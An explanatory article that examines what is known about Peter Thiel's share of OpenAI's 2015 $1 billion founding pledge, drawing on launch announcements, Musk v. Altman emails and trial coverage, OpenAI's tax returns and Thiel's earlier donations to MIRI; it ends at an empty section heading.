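# Peter Thiel's share in OpenAI's $1 billion founding pledge of December 2015

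## How the $1 billion pledge was put together

Peter Thiel is an American technology investor who co-founded the payments company PayPal, the data-analysis company Palantir and the venture capital firm Founders Fund. In December 2015, OpenAI, the artificial intelligence laboratory that later made ChatGPT, named him in its launch announcement as one of nine donors who had together committed $1 billion. OpenAI did not break down the pledge by donor, and no figure for Thiel's share is publicly known.

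OpenAI began as a charity. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) said it was incorporated in Delaware on 8 December 2015, three days before its launch, as a nonprofit corporation with charitable or educational purposes under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Its co-chairs were Sam Altman, who then ran the startup accelerator Y Combinator (YC), and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer, and the machine-learning researcher Ilya Sutskever directed the research. The for-profit business came later. The original nonprofit still exists and took the name OpenAI Foundation in 2025.

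### The announcement

OpenAI (2015) listed its donors near the end of the launch post it published on 11 December. They were Altman, Brockman, Musk, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston of YC, Thiel, Amazon Web Services, the Indian technology company Infosys, and YC Research, which was YC's nonprofit research arm. OpenAI wrote that they "are donating to support OpenAI" and that "these funders have committed $1 billion" in total. It added in the same sentence that it expected "to only spend a tiny fraction of this in the next few years", a qualification that later retellings often drop.

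Those two sentences are the entire public statement of the pledge. They include no individual sums or payment dates, and it is unclear from them whether the two companies listed meant to give cash or services.

The wording is at least secure. On the day of the launch Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reprinted the full press release on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, and the donor paragraph there matches the one on OpenAI's site word for word. (The two texts do differ elsewhere. The 2015 version had AI spread as widely "as is possible safely", and OpenAI's page now has just "as possible".)

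Some reporters were less precise than OpenAI. AFP's *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015) called the money a pledge, but Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, wrote of "the $1 billion donated", as if it had already been paid. Bushell-Embling (2015), in *Tech leaders found $1bn OpenAI organisation*, counted Thiel among the "founding members", but OpenAI had used that phrase only for its engineers and scientists and had described Thiel only as a donor.

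### From $100 million to $1 billion

Most of what is known about the origin of the $1 billion figure comes from Musk's dispute with OpenAI. Musk sued in 2024 over OpenAI's shift to for-profit business. Both sides released old emails, and more came out at a jury trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

The correspondence begins in May 2015, when Altman asked Musk whether YC should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". In June Altman proposed five people to govern the project: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and himself. Thiel was not among them, and the email mentions him once, as an example of someone with the kind of part-time role at YC that Musk might take.

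The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) summarises an October exchange about money between Altman and Musk, which was Exhibit 7 at the trial. Altman suggested starting with a $100 million commitment from Musk and asked for another $30 million over five years. He told Musk that Gates had not yet committed, though Altman hoped to settle that within a week, and that Mark Zuckerberg would probably decline because Facebook had its own AI laboratory. Musk wanted to settle governance first, and replied that he did not want to pay for a project that ended up going in the wrong direction.

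This summary does not quite fit OpenAI's account. In a March 2024 post, OpenAI (2024) said that Altman and Brockman had first planned to raise $100 million in total. The two versions would agree if Musk was to give $30 million of that $100 million, but that is a guess about an email that The Verge paraphrased. Either way, the founders had in mind a total in the low hundreds of millions of dollars at most, and they were looking to Musk for a large part of it.

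Discussions in November 2015 were mostly about how to structure the organization. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published in December 2024, Altman proposed a Delaware nonprofit with the working name YC AI, and Musk objected that it sounded like a YC subsidiary. Musk thought an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit alongside it would probably work better. In another November 2015 exchange (Exhibit 12), he came to accept an "independent, pure play 501c3".

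The pledge grew to $1 billion in an email exchange on the evening of 22 November. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* has the full text. At 6:11 pm, Brockman sent Musk a draft of the launch post and asked for comments on its messaging. Musk replied about an hour and a half later with some advice on tone, then wrote that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" next to the spending of Google and Facebook. He proposed to "say that we are starting with a $1B funding commitment" and added, "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

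OpenAI's March 2024 post shortens this passage in its main text, leaving out "This is real" among other words. Fortune (2024) printed the whole passage, and its version matches the archive. The missing words count somewhat in Musk's favour, because they help show that he was promising the money would be there, and without them the email looks more like a proposal to pick an impressive number.

Musk chose the $1 billion total first, for how it would sound in a launch post, and offered to cover whatever the other donors didn't give. None of the emails described here lists nine pledges that add up to $1 billion.

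OpenAI launched nineteen days later, and the emails from those days are about recruiting. On 8 December Musk told Altman that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent". On launch day Altman asked Musk's permission to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, because he had heard that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the new staff. A billion dollars in backing presumably gave engineers weighing an offer from Google a reason to believe that OpenAI would still exist in a few years.

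OpenAI needed far less than $1 billion to start. Brockman told Musk in February 2016 that the founding team's standard salary was $275,000, with three exceptions (Brockman, Sutskever and the engineer Trevor Blackwell). At that rate, the other six founding members named at launch would cost about $1.65 million a year, less than a fifth of one percent of the pledge. Computing and the three other salaries would have added substantially to that, but "a tiny fraction" was a fair forecast of OpenAI's spending.

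### Whose billion it was

In 2015 OpenAI attributed the commitment to nine funders, but in its April 2025 counterclaims against Musk, its lawyers attributed it to him alone. They wrote that he had "pledged $1 billion in donations to the organization" and had never honoured the pledge. Later in the filing they were more careful, first asserting that the commitment would come from Musk and then adding that he would cover the shortfall if others did not come through. A promise to cover a shortfall differs from a $1 billion pledge because every dollar given by others reduces the amount owed.

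OpenAI had reasons to give both accounts. Naming many backers in 2015 helped the new laboratory recruit, and saying in 2025 that Musk had personally promised a large sum made his shortfall look worse. Musk's email of 22 November 2015 is better evidence than either account, because he wrote it before he had an announcement to defend or a lawsuit to win. It describes a promise to cover whatever other donors did not give.

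Musk's testimony that he promised "up to" a billion dollars also fits an offer to cover a remainder. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt on 29 April 2026, he conceded the promise in words that a courtroom update used as its headline, *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars, yes* (2026). He put the cash he actually gave at $38 million. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), which covers the same day in court, says OpenAI announced at its launch that Musk had committed as much as $1 billion, but the launch post contains no such statement. Retellings have increasingly attributed the collective pledge to Musk and left out Thiel and the other donors.

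Because Musk's backstop covered any shortfall, the total would have been $1 billion whether Thiel promised a token amount or a very large one, so it is almost no evidence of his share. If the other eight donors had promised $1 million each, Musk's part would have been $992 million. If they had promised $50 million each, it would have been $600 million, and OpenAI could have announced the same $1 billion commitment.

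Dividing the $1 billion equally among the nine backers gives about $111 million each, but that number is meaningless. It would be right only if Brockman, who was about to draw a salary from OpenAI, and the research arm of a startup accelerator had each promised as much as Musk or Amazon.

Until Musk's email, Altman and Brockman were planning to announce $100 million. They would hardly have chosen so low a figure if other donors had already promised several hundred million dollars, so the promises in hand on 22 November, including any from Thiel, probably came to less than $100 million altogether. This is weak evidence, inferred from the founders' behavior, and somebody may have promised much more in the nineteen days before the launch. Thiel's money does not come up in any of the 2015 exchanges described above, where the only outside prospects Altman discussed by name were Gates and Zuckerberg.

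### What a pledge to a charity is

A pledge is a promise to make a gift later. A donor such as Thiel got no stake in OpenAI by giving, and would have to buy one separately if OpenAI ever had shares to sell. As a nonprofit corporation, OpenAI had no shares to hand out, and its incorporation papers, which The Verge lists among the exhibits, include the standard assurance that it "is not organized for the private gain of any person". In November 2015, Musk planned for any surplus to go into the laboratory's cash reserves. The lack of equity made recruiting harder from the start, because Brockman was competing with companies that paid their researchers partly in stock, so he offered recruits stock in YC or SpaceX.

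Whether a charity can make a donor pay depends on the terms of the promise and on state law. A signed agreement to give a fixed sum by a fixed date is much easier to enforce than a stated intention to help. Musk's promise, the only one of the nine whose wording is public, was closer to a stated intention. It was one line in an email about a blog post, with no schedule and an amount that depended on other people. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk acknowledged on the witness stand that no contract had set the terms of the donation.

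In practice, Musk could easily stop giving. In August 2017 Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, wrote that he had held back the usual quarterly gift of $5 million and asked whether to keep doing so. Musk said yes. OpenAI's lawyers later emphasized the unpaid balance, but in the introduction to their 2025 counterclaims they ask the court to restrain Musk's campaign against OpenAI and hold him responsible for the damage done, not to make him pay the balance.

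A donor has little power over the charity either. Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law at Loyola University Chicago, told Fortune (2026) that donors who dislike how a charity later spends their money can generally only stop giving, unless they can prove that someone lied to them when they gave. Musk's suit rested partly on such a claim, but the advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

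There appears to be no public letter, email or agreement in which Thiel promised OpenAI a particular sum. Without one, an outsider cannot tell whether he made a legally enforceable commitment or simply told Altman that he would help.

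## How much was paid, and what can be traced to Thiel

The OpenAI nonprofit received about $133 million in contributions between 2016 and 2021, or 13% of the founding pledge. That total covers every donor, including some whom OpenAI had not named in 2015. None of the evidence below identifies a payment by Thiel, but the total and other donors' known gifts limit how much he could have paid.

### Contributions in the tax returns

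US charities report their income and spending to the tax authority each year on a return, Form 990. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, keeps a database of these returns, and its page *Openai Inc* gives the following figures.

| Year | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13,784,637 | $11,237,676 | $2,569,398 |
| 2017 | $33,228,555 | $28,668,228 | $7,129,835 |
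| 2018 | $49,917,797 | $51,549,009 | $2,172,385 |
| 2019 | $33,580,000 | $3,332,917 | $30,772,197 |
| 2020 | $2,661,461 | $12,990,543 | $21,263,438 |
| 2021 | $3,066 | $1,389,564 | $19,885,602 |
| Total | $133,175,516 | $109,167,937 | |

The returns for 2022 to 2024 add about $5 million, nearly all of it from 2023.

Contributions largely stopped after 2019 because OpenAI had another source of money. In March 2019 it announced a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment, and it moved its employees and almost all of its intellectual property there. After that, a donor who had planned to pay over many years would have had much less reason to continue.

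OpenAI (2025) accepted the total in an October 2025 motion, stating that it had received approximately $133.2 million in charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020. The public copy omits the breakdown that follows this figure. In a March 2024 post, its first response to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Those limits are consistent with the tax returns. If Musk gave $38 million, as he testified in 2026, everyone else gave about $95 million.

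(Musk's own public figure used to be much higher. He wrote in March 2023 that he had donated about $100 million, and when OpenAI's lawyer raised this at trial, KTVU reports, he answered "I was mistaken." A donor's recollection, or a friend's, would be a poor substitute for a record in Thiel's case too.)

The nonprofit's net assets at the end of 2018 would have covered only about two weeks of spending at that year's rate. If Thiel or anyone else had firmly promised tens of millions of dollars, the obvious time to ask for it was late 2017, when Musk was withholding his quarterly gifts. According to OpenAI's 2024 post, Reid Hoffman "bridged the gap to cover salaries and operations". Thiel may also have helped, or may already have paid his part, but OpenAI has not said so.

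OpenAI's accounts also give reason to doubt that it held large signed pledges. Under the usual US rules, a charity records an unconditional promise of money as income straight away and lists the unpaid part among its assets. At the end of 2016, a year after the launch, OpenAI's total assets were $2.7 million. If OpenAI followed those rules, most of the $1 billion consisted of promises too loose or too conditional to record. That would be true of Musk's promise, and of Thiel's unless it was very small.

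### A ceiling for Thiel's share

Thiel can have given at most what remains of the nonprofit's donations after subtracting other donors' known gifts. Musk's gifts are the best documented. The court's January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, on FindLaw, puts them at approximately $38 million. This included $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017 and $12.7 million for rent on OpenAI's offices from September 2016 to September 2020. Without the rent, about $25 million remains, or roughly five quarterly gifts.

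Gabe Newell, who runs the video game company Valve, was not among the donors OpenAI named in 2015. PC Gamer's *Gabe Newell was an enthusiastic supporter of OpenAI in 2018* describes a court filing that lists contributions from people other than Musk between 2016 and 2020. The second largest is $20,008,279 from Newell in 2018. The odd amount suggests he gave shares or another asset rather than cash, though there might be another explanation.

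Altman's gifts are less clear. KTVU reports that he testified to donating more than $20 million in cash, but that figure might include money he lent. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that OpenAI's 2016 application for tax-exempt status listed a $10 million loan from him among its assets. The calculation below leaves out his gifts because subtracting any loans would make the ceiling too low.

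The last large donor is Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization in the effective altruism movement, funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its grant to OpenAI is usually given as $30 million over three years from 2017. OpenAI's tax returns are consistent with a large grant, because they list Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, as a director from 2017 to 2021. But the $30 million figure goes last in the calculation because it is less well supported here than the other gifts, coming from neither a tax return nor court testimony.

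| Donor | Gift, in millions | Left for all other donors, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| All contributions, 2016 to 2021 | | $133.2 |
| Elon Musk | $38.0 | $95.2 |
| Gabe Newell | $20.0 | $75.2 |
| Open Philanthropy (less certain) | $30.0 | $45.2 |

The $45.2 million is an upper bound on what Thiel and all the remaining donors gave together, not an estimate of Thiel's share. Those donors include Altman, Hoffman, any other 2015 backers who paid in money, and everyone who joined later. If Altman did give more than $20 million, the rest, including Thiel, gave at most about $25 million. If the Open Philanthropy grant is not subtracted, the upper bound is $75.2 million.

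Newell's rank gives a tighter limit. If his gift was the second largest from anyone but Musk, only one donor other than Musk can have given more than $20 million. That donor would be Open Philanthropy if its grant came to $30 million, or Altman if he gave as much as he testified. In either case, Thiel gave at most $20 million, or 2% of the founding pledge. This assumes that the filing adds up each donor's gifts, in which case the figures for Altman and Open Philanthropy can hardly both be right. If it lists each payment separately, a donor could have given more than Newell in several smaller payments, and the looser limit of $45.2 million would apply.

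The $12.7 million for rent should be subtracted only if OpenAI counted it as a contribution. If Musk paid the landlord directly and OpenAI didn't count the money, the ceiling would rise by that amount. The order describes Musk as having "provided just under $10 million to OpenAI" for office space after he left the board, which suggests that the money did go to OpenAI. If he paid at an even monthly rate, the rent money would also account for nearly all the contributions of 2020, so any sizable payment by Thiel probably came earlier.

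Companies are a bigger complication. Microsoft gave OpenAI discounted computing in 2016 in return for being named a sponsor, and Amazon Web Services may have met its part of the founding pledge in a similar way. Charities generally leave donated services out of the contributions line of Form 990, so the nonprofit probably received more than $133 million in help. Some help never went through its books. Musk, for example, gave Teslas to Altman and others, according to KTVU. Thiel could have made similar gifts, but there is no sign that he did, and they would be hard to count as payments on the pledge.

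### The search for a payment

The closest thing to direct evidence is in notes that Greg Brockman took in November 2017, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), a reply to Musk's court filings. The notes record a conversation in which Musk complained about how hard it was to raise money. Musk said he had worked hard on Bill Gates, who had not even stopped by the office, and that Moskovitz had donated but did not show up in person. He also said he had not expected to be providing 70% of the cash, and that "there are all these names on the website and they haven't contributed."

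Thiel's was one of those names, but Musk did not single him out. Musk was exaggerating at least a little, because he also named Hoffman, who was helping to pay OpenAI's bills around that time. He was also arguing that nobody would give OpenAI the billions it wanted, which gave him a reason to make the other donors sound stingy. Brockman's notes are not a transcript, so the wording may not be exact.

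Musk's account is largely consistent with the figures, though. He gave just under $10 million of his $38 million after leaving the board in February 2018, so he had given about $28 million by then. The nonprofit received $47 million in contributions in 2016 and 2017, which puts his share for those years at about 60%. It could well have been 70% in early November, before the last gifts of the year arrived. Everyone else gave about $19 million, including Moskovitz's money and presumably some of Hoffman's. Thiel had paid at most a modest part of that $19 million by the end of 2017, whatever he had promised in December 2015.

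An OpenAI "About" page from around the same time, kept in Open Philanthropy's grant files, still listed Thiel as one of six individual sponsors, along with Altman, Brockman, Hoffman, Jessica Livingston and Musk. The copy is undated but probably from 2017. It gives a full-time staff of 60 and links to Microsoft alongside Amazon Web Services, Infosys and YC Research, so it must be later than Microsoft's 2016 deal. It does not mention Newell, whose donation appeared on OpenAI's website in 2018.

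This page is poor evidence that Thiel had paid. About two years after the launch, OpenAI wrote there, in the present tense, that it "is sponsored by individuals and companies". But the six people listed are exactly the six individuals in the launch post, so OpenAI may have copied the old list. These are also very probably the names Musk was complaining about. The page is decent evidence that Thiel had not asked OpenAI to remove his name.

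On 29 April 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit, the court admitted a joint stipulation, a list of facts that both sides accept, as exhibit DX 1293. According to an index of the exhibits on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, the stipulation has 56 paragraphs and includes "the contribution ledger". That ledger is the best place to start looking for Thiel's share. An entry for Thiel would replace the ceiling above with an actual figure. If the ledger is complete and doesn't list him, that would be strong evidence that he gave nothing under his own name.

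Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the nine jurors decided on 18 May, after two hours, that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. They did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose, and the verdict settled nothing about the donors. Musk has said he will appeal, but an appeal over the deadline would be unlikely to affect the donation figures, because neither side disputes them.

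The annual tax returns of the Thiel Foundation, Thiel's private charity, would show any grant it made to OpenAI between 2015 and 2020, because private foundations must publicly list their grant recipients on Form 990-PF. Accounts of the foundation's giving usually mention anti-aging research and the Seasteading Institute, which promotes floating cities, but not OpenAI. Even if the returns list no grant to OpenAI, Thiel could have given his own money, since individuals do not have to publish their charitable gifts. Neither Thiel nor OpenAI appears to have stated an amount.

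### How a gift could stay out of sight

Charities report large donors' names to the tax authority on Schedule B, an attachment to Form 990, but a charity like OpenAI can remove the names from the public copy. The $49.9 million that OpenAI reported for 2018 includes $20 million from Newell, though the public return doesn't identify him as a donor. Any of the yearly totals could likewise include a gift from Thiel.

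Even the full Schedule B might not list Thiel. Many rich people give through a donor-advised fund, a charitable account run by a sponsor such as Fidelity or Vanguard. The donor pays money into the account and takes the tax deduction at once. The sponsor then owns the money, and the donor can only advise on where to send it. Sponsors nearly always follow the advice, but because the grant comes from the sponsor, the charity may record it under the sponsor's name.

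OpenAI's earliest donors had another reason to use an intermediary. The IRS had not yet approved OpenAI as a charity, so a nonprofit called YC.org acted as its fiscal sponsor, taking tax-deductible gifts and passing the money on. Musk first gave this way on OpenAI's instructions. If Thiel paid in early 2016, OpenAI may well have told him to do the same. OpenAI's return would then have counted his money as a grant from YC.org, and his name would have been on YC.org's Schedule B, which the public cannot see either.

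Musk gave to OpenAI through YC.org at first and later through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. In their October 2025 motion, OpenAI's lawyers argued that because of this "Musk did not make any cash donations to OpenAI" and so had no right to sue over how OpenAI used the money. Nineteen months earlier, OpenAI had credited him with up to $45 million. The judge denied the motion and noted in her order that neither side could point to a case where YC.org or a fund had failed to pass on Musk's money when directed. A strict list of OpenAI's direct donors could leave out Musk, who gave more than anyone else, even though his money arrived. Thiel's absence from a donor list can't be interpreted without knowing whether the list names the original donors or the intermediaries.

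The lack of a public record from before the lawsuit proves very little about what Thiel gave. OpenAI's website named Newell as a donor in 2018, but the amount of his gift, $20 million, became public only through the court case. Thiel could have given several million dollars and left no more of a public record than Newell did.

This explains how a payment by Thiel could be missing from the record, but it isn't evidence that he made one. Since 2024, OpenAI has had an incentive to talk about its other donors, because it wanted to show that Musk had supplied less than a third of the money. When it made that argument in a post, it named Hoffman but not Thiel. It may have been respecting Thiel's privacy, or it may have considered a gift of a million dollars too small to mention. A gift of $15 million or $20 million would have put him close to Newell, among the nonprofit's largest donors, and would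 probably have come up by now in OpenAI's posts or in coverage of the trial. Thiel most likely gave a few million dollars at most, and he may have given nothing.

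## Why Thiel backed OpenAI

Thiel does not appear to have publicly explained, in 2015 or since, why he backed OpenAI. The closest he has come is a remark about another organization. In a talk at the Oxford Union, which a blogger transcribed in *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), he recalled feeling by 2015 that an AI nonprofit he had long supported was no longer "pushing the AI thing as fast as before". The transcribed passage doesn't mention OpenAI, so his reasons have to be inferred from what he said and paid for before December 2015.

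Four motives are plausible, and they predict different things.

| Motive | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about AI risk | A substantial gift and some say in how OpenAI was run | A small gift, no role, or a belief that the danger was remote |
| His tie to Altman | The use of his name and perhaps a modest gift | Signs that someone else recruited him |
| A counterweight to Google | Warnings about Google's power over AI | Ease with Google's position |
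| A belief that technology had stagnated | A grant about the size of his other science grants | A view that AI already had enough money |

### Worry about AI risk

Thiel began giving to AI causes ten years before OpenAI's launch. His money went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it was renamed in 2013. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Thiel matched donations up to $100,000 in a fundraiser that began in December 2005. He joined the group's board of advisors on 13 February 2006, and he and later his foundation kept giving until 2015.

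MIRI's *Top Contributors* puts the Thiel Foundation's total at $1,627,000, without a breakdown by year. Spread over ten years, that is about $160,000 a year. The Thiel Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* (2015), which covers 2014, shows a $250,000 grant to MIRI. Only four charities got more that year, but the grant was just 3% of the $8 million the foundation paid out.

These were small sums for a billionaire and large ones for MIRI. A reader's comment under *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk*, a forum post discussed below, calls him MIRI's top donor "throughout its history". (Several donors have since passed him. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn is ahead by $4,447, and Open Philanthropy by more than $14 million.)

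Thiel also gave the group some of his time. From 2006 to 2012 it ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, about a future in which machines become more intelligent than people. The second summit opened in September 2007 with a party for perhaps 100 guests at Thiel's San Francisco townhouse, where the interviewer in Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* first met him. In 2013, according to the introduction to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, he spoke at a summit of the effective altruism movement, which uses evidence and argument to try to do the most good and has become a major funder of AI safety.

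It is less clear what Thiel thought he was paying for. When he began giving, the purpose on the institute's tax returns was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", "friendly" meaning safe for humans. A donor could support that because he feared AI or because he wanted it sooner. A speaker biography from SMU, a university in Texas, says that he funds the institute's "artificial intelligence research" and does not mention risk. At Oxford he described the early institute as "accelerationist", though he had turned against it by then, which may have colored his memory. Whatever first attracted him, he was still paying for safety research in 2014. MIRI had announced in April 2013 that it would do less public outreach and more mathematical research on friendly AI, and his foundation gave it $250,000 the following year.

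Thiel's clearest statement on AI from the period came after a talk about his book *Zero to One*, published in September 2014, when someone asked whether he was as afraid of AI as Musk was. *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk* has the transcript. Thiel compared the arrival of general AI, a machine with the full range of human-like abilities, to aliens landing on Earth. He said people would first ask whether the aliens were friendly, and only later what they meant for the economy. He thought general AI was "unlikely to happen any time soon" and said this made him less worried than he would otherwise be. But he also called AI "probably the one area of technology that I think would be worrisome", because nobody had any idea how to make it friendly.

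So Thiel took the danger seriously but thought it was far off. Someone with those views might well give money to a new laboratory that promised to be careful, but would have little reason to give tens of millions of dollars right away.

His foundation's accounts show no sign of a very large gift either. ProPublica's *The Thiel Foundation* lists its charitable spending as $9.4 million in 2015 and $9.7 million in both 2016 and 2017, and it never spent more than $11.2 million in a year between 2011 and 2020. A $10 million grant to OpenAI would have roughly doubled a normal year's spending, unless the foundation cut nearly everything else. A $1 million grant could easily fit within these totals.

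Thiel doesn't seem to have sought a role at OpenAI. He was an advisor at MIRI within two months of the start of his first matching campaign. But he was not among the five people Altman proposed in June 2015 to govern the future OpenAI, and no later document described here gives him a say in running it. A donor whose main concern was safety would probably have wanted a say.

### The tie to Altman

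Thiel had backed Altman well before OpenAI existed. In April 2012 Altman and his brother Jack started a venture capital firm, Hydrazine Capital. ONE's *Hydrazine Capital*, an entry in a company database, lists Thiel as one of the firm's two notable investors. Altman reportedly raised an initial $21 million, mainly from Thiel and from what Altman himself had made selling his startup, Loopt. How much each man put in is not public. If Thiel supplied even a quarter, he put about three times as much into Altman's fund as his foundation gave MIRI in total.

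The other investor that ONE names is the University of Michigan. Fortune (2023) reports that the university's endowment put $105 million into Hydrazine's second fund and $75 million into its fourth. Thiel invested earlier, when Altman had much less of a record as an investor, so his money was more of a bet on Altman himself. Still, Thiel could expect a return on that investment, which he could not from a gift to OpenAI.

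In March 2015, nine months before OpenAI's launch, Thiel became a part-time partner at YC. Altman (2015), in *Welcome Peter*, wrote that YC generally avoided people from other investment firms because of the "obvious conflict", but that Thiel was too good to pass up. In a personal note, which Business Insider's *Billionaire investor Peter Thiel just joined startup incubator Y Combinator* quotes, Altman called him one of the two people who had taught him most about investing in startups. (The other was Paul Graham, YC's co-founder.)

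Altman and Thiel were also friends. SFist (2016) quotes a New Yorker profile in which Altman's backup plan for a pandemic is to fly with "his friend Peter Thiel" to Thiel's house in New Zealand. In the same passage, Altman lists an attack by AI among the likelier ways for the world to end, so the two men had probably discussed the subject, though no record of such a conversation is public.

A request from Altman would best explain the timing of Thiel's support. Thiel had been interested in AI since at least 2005, but he joined the donor list the year he joined YC, and Altman was organizing both. Four of the nine names on the list belonged to YC or its circle of partners: Altman, Jessica Livingston, YC Research and Thiel. Thiel could also have granted such a request with little or no money, because OpenAI wanted its launch to attract engineers and a famous investor's name would have helped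 with that.

Altman was not Thiel's only friend on the list. Musk and Hoffman had both worked with Thiel at PayPal, so half of the six individual donors came from there. According to the SMU biography, Thiel had also invested in the companies they went on to found, SpaceX and LinkedIn, through Founders Fund or privately. Either man could have asked him to donate. Altman is the most likely to have done so, because he was approaching donors in the 2015 emails, but none of those emails shows anyone asking Thiel for money.

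Thiel's formal tie to YC was short. In November 2017, Morris reported in *Y Combinator Has Quietly Cut Ties With Peter Thiel* that YC had added a line to Altman's welcome post saying Thiel was no longer affiliated with it. If Thiel's promise was mostly a favor to a colleague, he had less reason to keep paying once the tie ended.

### A counterweight to Google

Musk wanted OpenAI to keep Google from controlling advanced AI. According to *Elon Musk's Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse* (Vanity Fair, 2017), he thought it better to build very powerful AI first and share it with the world than to leave it with a small elite, even one that included his friends Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders.

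Thiel knew about Google's ambitions through Founders Fund, an early investor in DeepMind, which Google bought in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. The fund must have made a good profit, but neither its share of the price nor Thiel's personal gain is public. The profit doesn't show that he was happy with the sale. It alarmed Musk, who had also invested in DeepMind.

Thiel did not express the same alarm. When his questioner invited him to agree with Musk, he said that he was less worried, and the danger he described was that AI might be unfriendly to humans, whoever owned it. His book *Zero to One* also argues that monopolies can be good for progress because their profits let them plan for the long term, and Google is one of its main examples. It would be odd for him to fund a charity to give Google competition a year after it was published. He might have thought that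 AI was an exception, but there is no sign of this before the launch.

The DeepMind investment is more useful as evidence of his general attitude to AI. In the early 2010s Thiel was funding a nonprofit that studied how AI could go wrong, while his venture fund held shares in a company trying to build it. OpenAI proposed to do both the safety research and the building, so it would have suited him even if he had no quarrel with Google.

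### Stagnation and private money

Thiel had argued for years that technological progress had slowed since about the 1970s, with computing as the main exception, and that governments and universities had become too cautious to pay for ambitious research. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* calls him one of the main proponents of this idea, along with the economist Tyler Cowen.

Accordingly, his foundation's Breakout Labs program gave grants to young science companies, which is unusual for a charity. Fortune (2014) counted 19 companies funded in two years. One, Modern Meadow, received $350,000 to grow leather and meat from animal cells. The foundation's 2014 tax return lists six Breakout Labs grants of $150,000 to $350,000 each. They total $1.6 million, almost as much as the foundation has given MIRI altogether.

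The foundation also paid dozens of young people to work on their own projects instead of going to college. One of them, Christopher Olah, received $25,000 in 2014 and went on to do research at OpenAI and co-found its rival Anthropic. Another, Vitalik Buterin, the co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, received $29,167 that year and has since given MIRI $5.4 million, more than three times what Thiel's foundation gave it. These fellowships don't count as AI philanthropy, because Thiel was funding talented teenagers in all sorts of fields.

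By this measure, OpenAI was a natural project for Thiel to support. It was an ambitious research project outside government and the universities, working toward something he considered far off. If he treated it like his other science projects, he would have given a few hundred thousand dollars. His foundation's largest grant in 2014 was $697,400.

But AI was an odd place to look for neglected research in 2015. Computing was the one field that Thiel thought was still advancing, and Google and Facebook were already spending heavily on AI. OpenAI's founders were worried about being outbid for staff. Long-term AI research that no company controlled was scarcer, which may have mattered to Thiel. Even so, his views on stagnation would have justified hundreds of other projects equally well, so they can't explain why he chose OpenAI.

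### What the motives imply about the money

Thiel most likely backed OpenAI because Altman asked him to and he was already interested in AI. Altman's request explains the timing, and Thiel's ten years of donations to MIRI show that he would not have needed much persuading. Little evidence suggests that he was trying to restrain Google.

Thiel may also have been moving his support from MIRI to OpenAI. Timelines dates the end of his MIRI funding to 2015, the year he publicly backed OpenAI, and at Oxford he dated his disappointment with MIRI to the same year. If he was tired of people who wanted to slow AI down, a new laboratory set up to build it would have appealed to him. This explanation fits the dates well, but it relies on his memory of his feelings more than seven years later, and he might have stopped funding MIRI for an unrelated reason.

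Thiel could have had any of these reasons without making a large gift. If he was doing a friend a favor, he could have given nothing, and if he was replacing his grants to MIRI, he might have given $250,000 a year. Even if he had given OpenAI as much in its first year as his foundation gave MIRI in ten, that would have been less than 0.2% of the founding pledge.

His foundation's habits are only a rough guide to what Thiel might have given OpenAI, because he sometimes spent far more on things he cared about. In May 2016 he told The New York Times that he had secretly spent about $10 million on lawsuits against the news site Gawker. He could have given OpenAI a similar amount without anyone noticing. But he had a personal grievance against Gawker, which had written about his sexuality in 2007, and nothing he said about AI before OpenAI's launch was nearly as urgent.

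## Thiel and OpenAI since the pledge

Thiel appears never to have held a formal role at OpenAI. The nonprofit's tax returns for 2016 to 2024, as summarized by ProPublica, never list him as a director or officer. Of the six individuals on the 2015 donor list, Altman, Musk, Brockman and Hoffman sat on the board at some point, while Thiel and Jessica Livingston did not. The returns would not show an informal adviser, though, and Thiel reportedly advised Altman privately at least once.

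### The dinner in Los Angeles

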